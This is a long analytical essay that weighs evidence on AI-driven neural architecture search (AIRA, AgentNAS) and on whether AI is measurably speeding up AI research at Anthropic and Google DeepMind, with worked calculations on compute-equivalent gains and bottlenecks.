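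The scaling results are harder to interpret. AIRAformer-C scaled 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best Transformer. Together, these figures imply that Composer's design scaled about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2:

$$\frac{1.54}{1.71} = 0.90.$$

Yet Acun et al. report that their designs had a lower loss than Llama 3.2 at every size from 350 million to 8 billion weights. Both can be true, because a model can improve faster and still have a higher loss. The highlighted accuracy gains come from the two designs labelled D and the highlighted scaling gains from those labelled C, so none of the 14 architectures is the best on both measures. Because the best design was chosen separately for each measure, the selection effect could also contribute to the reported gains.

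AIRA-Design did less well against human designs. On two tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs, the agents' architectures fell 2.3% and 2.6% short of the best human results. On autoresearch, the best of many agents, a greedy agent with Claude Opus 4.5, reached 0.968 bits per byte, better than the published record. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, repeated runs of a similar agent had a standard deviation of 0.0027. If 20 equally good agents varied that much, the luckiest would beat the average by about 0.005.

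Outsiders could not check any of this when the paper appeared. *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, a catalogue entry by Scripps AI Enablement, reports that Meta had released no code or weights. It also reports that people had defined the design space, the building blocks and the evaluation.

### Agentic Neural Architecture Search

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports many more of the eight tests for a third system, AgentNAS, which divides the work between a language model and a conventional search. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes up to 160 networks with their training recipes, and the best becomes the starting design. The model then divides this design into slots and writes several alternatives for each, which creates a new search space. Finally, regularized evolution tries up to 160 combinations.

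AgentNAS achieved the best result on 11 of 17 tasks when compared with published networks designed by people or found by earlier searches. The language model's starting design alone beat the published results on 10. For seven of the tasks, the researchers hid the subject and told the language model only the shape of the data and the scoring rule, though it could also examine the data. AgentNAS achieved the best result on three of these seven tasks and eight of the ten others. The language model recognised the subject of only one of the seven, so remembered solutions probably explain little of its success on them.

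The random baseline is the most informative part. On six tasks, Jeong and colleagues replaced evolution with random search in the same space, from the same starting design. The table gives errors in percent, and its last column gives the standard deviation over ten complete runs of AgentNAS.

| Task | Starting design | Random search | Evolution | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (images on a sphere) | 45.08 | 43.96 | 38.71 | 3.93 |
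| CIFARTile (grids of four images) | 11.20 | 11.28 | 8.48 | 3.35 |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 33.84 | 33.51 | 31.39 | 2.82 |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 8.35 | 7.28 | 8.04 | 1.46 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Evolution and random search each won three of the six tasks, and all six gaps are smaller than the typical difference between two complete runs. Evolution may still have a real advantage on the three tasks it won, because complete runs each begin with a newly designed network and so vary more than these searches would. But with only one search of each kind per task, the claim that evolution is the better search method fails here, as it did in many older NAS spaces. Jeong and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that the search space contains many good designs.

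In this case a language model filled the search space, which makes a method claim for the whole system more plausible. Random search with 160 trials in this space had an error of 11.28% on CIFARTile. Random search with 1,000 trials in einspace, a very general space defined by people, had an error of 69.10%. But the training recipes also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the space alone.

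Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of the recipe by retraining their final networks with the one from einspace. On Spherical, the best einspace network had an error of 66.37% and AgentNAS 38.71%. With the einspace recipe, the AgentNAS network's error rose to 58.83%. The lead therefore splits into

$$\underbrace{66.37-58.83}_{\text{architecture: } 7.54} + \underbrace{58.83-38.71}_{\text{recipe: } 20.12} = 27.66.$$

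Nearly three quarters of AgentNAS's lead over einspace came from the training recipe. On CIFARTile, the architecture accounted for about two thirds of the lead, and on Chesseract for all of it. On NinaPro and Darcy Flow, AgentNAS lost to einspace when both used the einspace recipe. Jeong and colleagues say that the gains come mainly from the architecture, but the balance depends on the task. The einspace recipe may also be a poor fit for AgentNAS's networks, in which case the comparison overstates the recipe's share.

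The main tables report one run per task, and repeating the whole search changed some of the headline results. On Spherical, the reported run had an error of 38.71%, but ten runs averaged 45.21%, which cuts the lead over the best earlier network from 9.5 percentage points to 3.0. On Language, the error rises from 0.49% to 2.10%, about the same as the earlier best of 2.08%. On Darcy Flow, the new network still beats the earlier best.

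The ten runs also test whether the conventional search improves on the language model's own design. It did on Spherical, CIFARTile and Chesseract, with p-values of 0.014, 0.042 and 0.005, but only Chesseract meets a cautious threshold of 0.008 (0.05 divided by the six tasks). The full system also used up to twice as many trials as the language model alone. When Jeong and colleagues gave both the same number of trials, switching to conventional search was better in several combinations of task and language model, but not all.

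The search sometimes chose a design with a lower validation error but a higher test error. On Language, the first network that the language model proposed had a test error of 0.32%. The search then reduced the validation error from 9.98% to 5.98%, but the design it chose had a test error of 0.85%. Jeong and colleagues report this openly. They kept the test scores out of the search and published them for the early designs as well.

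Many AgentNAS networks are larger than the ones they beat, so the researchers repeated three tasks with a limit on the number of weights. AgentNAS still beat networks from GAEA DARTS, an improved version of DARTS, on all three. On CIFAR-100, the AgentNAS network had an error of 18.10% with 4.1 million weights, while the GAEA DARTS network had an error of 24.02% with 4.9 million. This is good evidence for the result claim on these tasks, though the AgentNAS search took far more computing time than GAEA DARTS.

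No experiment tested large models or text generation, so nobody knows whether the approach would help with the language models that matter most for AI progress. An outside replication would be affordable because the code is public and the 17 main runs cost $988 in total, including $220 for the language model.

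## From a single discovery to a rate of progress

A discovery can pass every test and still make little difference to how fast AI improves. To use it in a forecast, one first has to measure it in a unit that also applies to other progress. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates this gain from published results in which a smaller model with an improvement beats a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's gives a minimum estimate of the gain.

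Gundlach and colleagues let the gain depend on scale. If the old method uses compute *C* and the new one matches its performance with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain at that scale is *f*(*C*). A gain of 1.25 means the new method needs 20% less compute.

Architecture papers usually report accuracy, so readers have to convert it themselves. The ASI-Arch finalists, for example, had an average lead of 0.77 points on the search benchmarks. In its smaller version, DeltaNet gained about 2.8 points each time the logarithm of the amount of data rose by one, so the lead is worth about

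$$e^{0.77/2.8} = 1.32$$

times as much data. Dividing by the 1.22 to 1.47 times as much data that the faster baseline could process in the same time leaves a gain of roughly 0.90 to 1.08 per hour of training, which may be no saving at all.

### The yearly gain that research already delivers

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The published pretraining estimates Ho collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

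Several sources put the yearly gain much lower than tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher estimate by fitting lines to the least compute used at each level of capability.

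The range is so wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds that the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies a yearly gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million times.

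These figures also include gains from better training data and gains that appear only because developers apply older methods at larger scale. Newly invented algorithms therefore probably contribute less each year than the totals suggest.

### An illustrative discount

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose that an agent reports a new design with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.20. Retesting with new seeds and clean data leaves 70% of the gain's logarithm, and half of that survives in large models. Logarithms are the right scale here because successive gains multiply. The remaining gain *G* follows from

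$$\ln G = 0.70 \times 0.50 \times \ln 1.20 = 0.064, \qquad G = 1.066,$$

or about 1.07.

Suppose also that random search on the same budget reported a gain of 1.15. If that shrinks in the same way, it leaves 1.050. The search method itself then adds

$$\frac{1.066}{1.050} = 1.015,$$

or about 1.5%. The rest of the gain would have been available without it.

If research already makes training *g* times as efficient each year, a gain of *G* is worth

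$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

years of ordinary progress. With *g* = 3, the discovery is worth about three weeks, and the search method's own share about five days.

| Yearly gain from research | Value of the discovery | Value of the search method's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 34 days | 8 days |
| 3 times | 21 days | 5 days |
| 10 times | 10 days | 2 days |
| 50 times | 6 days | 1 day |

The faster research already moves, the less time a given discovery saves. The table also leaves out the possibility that someone else would have made the discovery. If another team would have published the same design two months later, the benefit lasts only those two months.

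### Why 105 discoveries are not a rate

ASI-Arch's developers counted 105 discoveries. If each had a gain of 1.066 and all of them stacked, the total would be

$$1.066^{105} \approx 800.$$

The gains from a single search cannot be combined, because a model can use only one of the designs at a time. If they could, they would amount to about six years of research at threefold yearly progress. Even compatible improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined such improvements, the logarithm of the total gain was only about two thirds of the sum of the logarithms of the separate gains.

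In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, each record does build on earlier ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count 77 records that together reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. The average record therefore made training about 4.6% faster:

$$\left(\frac{45}{1.4}\right)^{1/77} = 1.046.$$

But records differ greatly in size. Muon, an optimiser that people invented for the competition, cut the time by 21%. Contestants credited four recent records to AI systems, and two of these cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. On a logarithmic scale, Muon's reduction was about eleven times as large as those two combined.

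Doubling the speed of research is a demanding target by comparison. At threefold yearly progress, it would take about 17 discoveries a year like the one in the example, since

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 1.066} \approx 17.$$

All 17 would have to stack, and all would have to be improvements that people would not otherwise have found.

### What parity with random search implies

When a search strategy only matches random search, progress depends mainly on how many candidates researchers can test. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft essay, describes the extreme case, in which the quality of one design reveals nothing about the quality of any other. Intelligence would then help researchers choose designs only by keeping them from trying the same one twice. More chips would speed up discovery, and so would methods that evaluate each candidate with less compute, such as weight sharing.

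However, parity does not prove that more compute would help. Most designs in the DARTS space are about equally accurate, so even thousands of extra draws would gain little. Compute determines the rate of progress only where more draws still produce better designs.

Cunningham contrasts the random case with two others. If similar designs have similar quality, a simple rule such as hill-climbing is enough, as it was in NAS-Bench-101. If quality follows a deeper pattern, a searcher that understands the pattern can predict good designs far from any it has tried. Cunningham expects AI to help most in the last case, and gives protein folding as an example.

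### Exhausting a search space and widening it

Returns diminish quickly within a fixed search space. Suppose design quality follows a bell curve and tests measure it exactly. Increasing the number of random designs tested from 16 to 214 then improves the best one by 1.00 standard deviation on average, and increasing it from 214 to 10,000 adds another 1.08. If the space has a best design, the gains eventually stop.

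Cunningham and Shetty model a similar limit for agents. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. The share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

Here λ is the share of improvements the agent can find, *x<sub>H</sub>* and *x<sub>A</sub>* are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and *r<sub>H</sub>* and *r<sub>A</sub>* are the rates at which each finds improvements. Suppose the agent can find 40% of the improvements, and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The cheapest plan is to use the agent until it has found five sixths of that 40%, which is a third of all improvements, and then to pay people instead. The agent has then produced a single jump, and progress continues at the same proportional rate as before the agent was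 used.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on the speedrun after people had already made most of the easy improvements. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement. In six long runs, the agents achieved what people could for between $0 and $3,000 of labour, or an improvement of at most about 1.2%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared on retesting. The estimate of human cost is uncertain because it comes partly from interviews with only two contributors.

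A stronger model can make more progress. On a related task, Prime Intellect recorded that Claude Opus 4.8 saved 110 training steps in its first 24 hours and Fable 5 saved 280. Cunningham and Shetty expect such a jump with each new generation of models. Frequent releases could make the jumps look like smooth progress.

An agent can also get past the limit by widening the search space. Muon gave researchers a new kind of optimiser to use and improve in much larger models, and later speedrun records built on the extra connections between layers that a contestant had borrowed from image networks. Each such idea gives the next search easier improvements to find. Evidence that agents open up new spaces therefore matters more to a forecast than a long list of improvements within an old one.

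### Speeding up only part of the work

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, is the simplest way to combine them. Suppose that AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* years, so the overall speed-up is

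$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

| Share of work that AI speeds up | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

AlphaEvolve made an important program used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that this reduced training time by only 1%. If that program accounts for the whole reduction, it had taken up about 5% of the training time. At threefold yearly progress, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.

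The formula assumes that every task is necessary and that nobody can reorganise the work to avoid the slow ones. It also treats *p* as fixed, although better AI can take over more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology separately: more research work from each unit of compute, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. The difference becomes important late in the process. If AI already does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, doubling its speed raises *S* from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the part that only people can do raises it to 16.8.

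Faster algorithmic research would also speed up only part of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about five times a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold. If algorithmic research went twice as fast, efficiency would grow ninefold and effective compute 45-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is

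$$\frac{\ln 45}{\ln 15} = 1.41$$

times as fast, not twice.

### Whether experiment compute limits an acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that progress could keep accelerating once AI systems do all AI research, even without more hardware. Better algorithms would produce better or more numerous AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. The main objection is that researchers must test their ideas, and tests need compute. In METR's speedrun experiments, for example, testing made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its agents tested wastefully.

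Epoch AI made the objection precise with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs. Davidson restates it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

*Y* is the speed of algorithmic progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, each equal to 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, unlimited labour with fixed compute can raise the speed to no more than

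$$Y_{max} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

Epoch took ρ = −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. That value gives a maximum of about six times today's speed, and ρ = −0.2 gives a maximum of 32 times.

Davidson replies that AI research differs from manufacturing. Researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better or stop them early, and only one of these approaches has to work. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest models fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This last point is weaker than it looks, because training compute grew enormously over the same period and may have caused much of the measured progress.

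Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily staff can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They checked how strongly these companies shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In a model that counts all research compute equally, a 1% change in relative prices shifted the ratio of compute to staff by 2.58%, so the two replace each other easily. A second model counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can afford. Its estimate was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more such experiments.

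These data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The number of large experiments was therefore constant in their data, which makes the second result especially fragile. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate needed new experiments because its data and assumptions were less reliable than most people realised.

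Another version of the objection concerns the size of the final model as well as the number of experiments. If the most valuable algorithms pay off only at large scale, researchers need large training runs to recognise them and to benefit from them. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the most helpful improvements at scale also need the most compute to find and validate.

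The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, put the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition is

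$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>R</sub>* are the yearly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, and *u* is the fraction by which one more point on a capability index raises research effort. The 6.5 describes how strongly that index responds to efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Assuming that efficiency and effort both triple each year, the threshold for *u* is about 15%. Laboratory staff reported speed-ups that imply a value of about 9%, which is below the threshold but seems to be rising.

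This conclusion depends heavily on the yearly gain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{6.5} = 7\%,$$

and 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff reports behind the 9% are too optimistic, so the true figure could lie on either side of the lower threshold too.

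### What NAS changed in computer vision

NAS is a historical case of experiments coming to need less compute. The DARTS search used 5,600 times less than Zoph and Le's, but the error of the resulting networks fell by less than one percentage point.

Some products of NAS did find wide use. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, both published by Google researchers in 2019, became standard image networks, and the programming libraries PyTorch and Keras include them. People did much of the design of both. EfficientNet enlarges a network found by search, using a human-written rule that increases depth, width and image size together. For MobileNetV3, automated methods chose the structure and trimmed the layers, and people then rebuilt the slowest layers by hand. Both networks use building blocks from MobileNetV2, which people designed.

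Parts of searched designs have also spread. One early speedrun record used the squared activation function that the Primer search had found. The function and a known normalisation technique together produced a 32% speed-up, but there is no separate figure for the function's contribution.

It is harder to find a sign that vision research as a whole went faster. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that effective training compute rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, of which a factor of 300,000 came from using more compute. The remaining factor of 25 came from efficiency, or about 1.71 times a year. By 2019, training a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image network of 2012, took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The last year's gain was therefore

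$$\frac{44}{25} = 1.76,$$

almost the same as before. An EfficientNet set the 2019 mark. Even if the search deserved all the credit for that step, it was worth only about one year of progress at the earlier rate.

This measure could easily miss a small acceleration. It uses a low level of accuracy, and the NAS designers mostly wanted networks that needed little compute to run, not to train. Estimates of the underlying rate also disagree. Epoch AI cites a 2022 study that puts progress in vision algorithms at about 2.5 times a year. If choosing architectures had taken 10% of the time spent on vision research and NAS had cut that to zero, research would have gone 11% faster, and the yearly gain would have risen from 1.71 to about 1.81. The final year's gain of 1.76 is midway between those two figures, so it fits that speed-up and no speed-up equally well.

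## What measured speed-ups show and where the NAS comparison fails

Nobody measured the pace of computer-vision research precisely enough to tell whether NAS had sped it up. AI companies now measure their own pace, with differing results. An outside evaluator found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind found no significant change in its own speed. Claims of faster progress need the same checks as claimed discoveries, including a fair baseline, an allowance for noise and evidence that outsiders can examine.

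### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed of these measurements. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

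Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. A speed-up of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. The original index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model *m* a capability *C<sub>m</sub>* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>*. It chooses these numbers so that the formula

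$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a_b(C_m-D_b)]}$$

fits the observed scores as closely as possible. Here *a<sub>b</sub>* describes how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.

METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

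Saturated benchmarks, on which models already solve nearly everything, are one reason why such assumptions matter. If *a<sub>b</sub>* is 1, a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark means a capability gain of

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41,$$

while a rise from 98% to 99% means a gain of

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} = 0.70.$$

Near the top of the scale, a few hard questions can move the index more than a large improvement in the middle. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

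The baseline is also uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration too. Suppose a company's index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one exceptional model adds another 9. Progress that year is 1.9 times the usual rate, but it may return to normal the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with one jump at Claude Mythos. Including newer internal models makes a lasting change seem more likely, and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.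 METR relied on Anthropic's records for the internal models and did not test them itself.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, Anthropic's pace without that help would be

$$1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 1.18$$

times the old one. AI would then be making progress 1.9/1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3.

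METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The staff it interviewed disagreed on the cause. One researcher said AI made it practical to try many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The timing of an acceleration cannot show what caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began improving about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of improvement without AI systems doing the research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so its estimate mostly measures a further acceleration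 after the one Epoch AI found.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements from intermediate stages of development, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers move faster.

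Readers can examine the index, the range of estimates and METR's description of its methods, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. AI's contribution is therefore harder to verify than the acceleration itself. METR's assessment is still better evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. But it is closer to an audit than a replication, since no other team can repeat the analysis.

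METR's access also showed how much the wording of a public claim can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a value above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

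The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

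### Claude's share of the work and Google DeepMind's steady index

Anthropic had published a different measurement in September. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each part.

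Leading goes beyond helping, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes it as making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. A model may judge this differently from a person, and models from the same company may share a bias in Claude's favour. People could check the ratings by judging a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's verdicts. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor figures like this one.

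Even if 26% is an accurate share of working time and Claude's part took no time, the partial-automation formula gives an overall speed-up of only 1/0.74 = 1.35. Doubling the pace would also require people to work much faster on the tasks they still lead.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated the lab's progress (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. Google credited the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

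Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later gave AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict the October finding. If new improvements are getting harder to find, AI could do much of the work behind each model while the overall pace stays the same. The situation may also have changed since October, but an interview is weaker evidence of that than a new measurement would be.

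### Why the measures disagree

Some of Anthropic's figures suggest much more than a doubling. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) describes a securities filing in which the company said each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

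| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer | More than 45 times the 2024 level | The code may be longer or less useful |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed | About 12 times | People may misjudge their speed, or save time on work that was not causing delays |
| AI research work led by Claude | 26% | The share depends on how Anthropic defines and weights the work |
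| Growth of the capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Saturated benchmarks and a slow baseline can exaggerate it |

A forecast requires an estimate of how a speed-up changes the number of months models take to reach a given level. The capability index comes closest to measuring this. Measures of coding don't capture it, because a researcher can write an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for it to run.

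The amount of code still provides some information about the speed-up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analysed an earlier figure that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If every experiment needed the same amount of code, this would mean eight times as many experiments. The true increase is probably smaller, since people use more code when it is easier to produce. Kwa tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

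Self-reports are less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Controlled trials avoid relying on self-reports by comparing work done with and without AI. In METR's trials, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, but data on newer tools suggest a speed-up (METR, 2026).

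But developers now tend to leave out the tasks where they expect AI to help most, and the trials probably miss the most active AI users. METR (2026) therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. The winner's curse in architecture search has the opposite effect, since it inflates the measured gains.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Part of progress comes from growth in training compute, which did not accelerate. Algorithms must therefore improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows *g*-fold, the required acceleration in algorithms is

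$$\frac{2\ln(5g)-\ln 5}{\ln g},$$

or 2.7 for *g* = 10 and 3.5 for *g* = 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays the same, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Improvements also become harder to find after several months of faster progress, which raises the estimate to about 10 times as much.

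This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence because other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double progress, but interprets an earlier statement by Anthropic as implying that the speed-up would have to be about 40-fold.

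### Where research agents differ from NAS

Conventional NAS could only combine operations that people had listed; DARTS, for example, chose among eight. More general searches, such as AutoML-Zero, could assemble new algorithms from basic operations, but people still defined the task and the score. A research agent can write a new operation, replace the training objective or rewrite the problem. On AI4AI-Bench, for example, agents trained a model to imitate computed solutions to Sokoban instead of having it learn by trial and error.

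This freedom matters because most of the gain in NAS came from the search space and the training recipe. Gideoni and colleagues made more progress on the uncertainty inequality by changing its formulation than AlphaEvolve made by searching within the old one. People made that change, but an agent could in principle make one too. In AgentNAS, a language model already creates the search space. The standard objection to NAS, that people did the important work in advance, is weaker when the system does that work itself.

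So far, agents have mostly used this freedom to recombine known methods. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found no highly significant, fully autonomous AI contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers did see early signs that such contributions could come soon.

Research agents also affect more of the work than NAS, which automated the choice of an architecture. Agents write code, fix crashes, run experiments and analyse the results. A better language model can be a better research agent, a kind of feedback NAS lacked because a better image classifier did not improve the next architecture search. On autoresearch, for example, the code-editing agent did much better with a stronger language model. Compute bottlenecks may limit this feedback.

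### Computer-checked proofs

AI-written proofs show that a result can be trustworthy even when nobody knows how good the method is. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well efficient algorithms can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Scott Aaronson describes these results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both theorems have proofs that the program Lean can check step by step.

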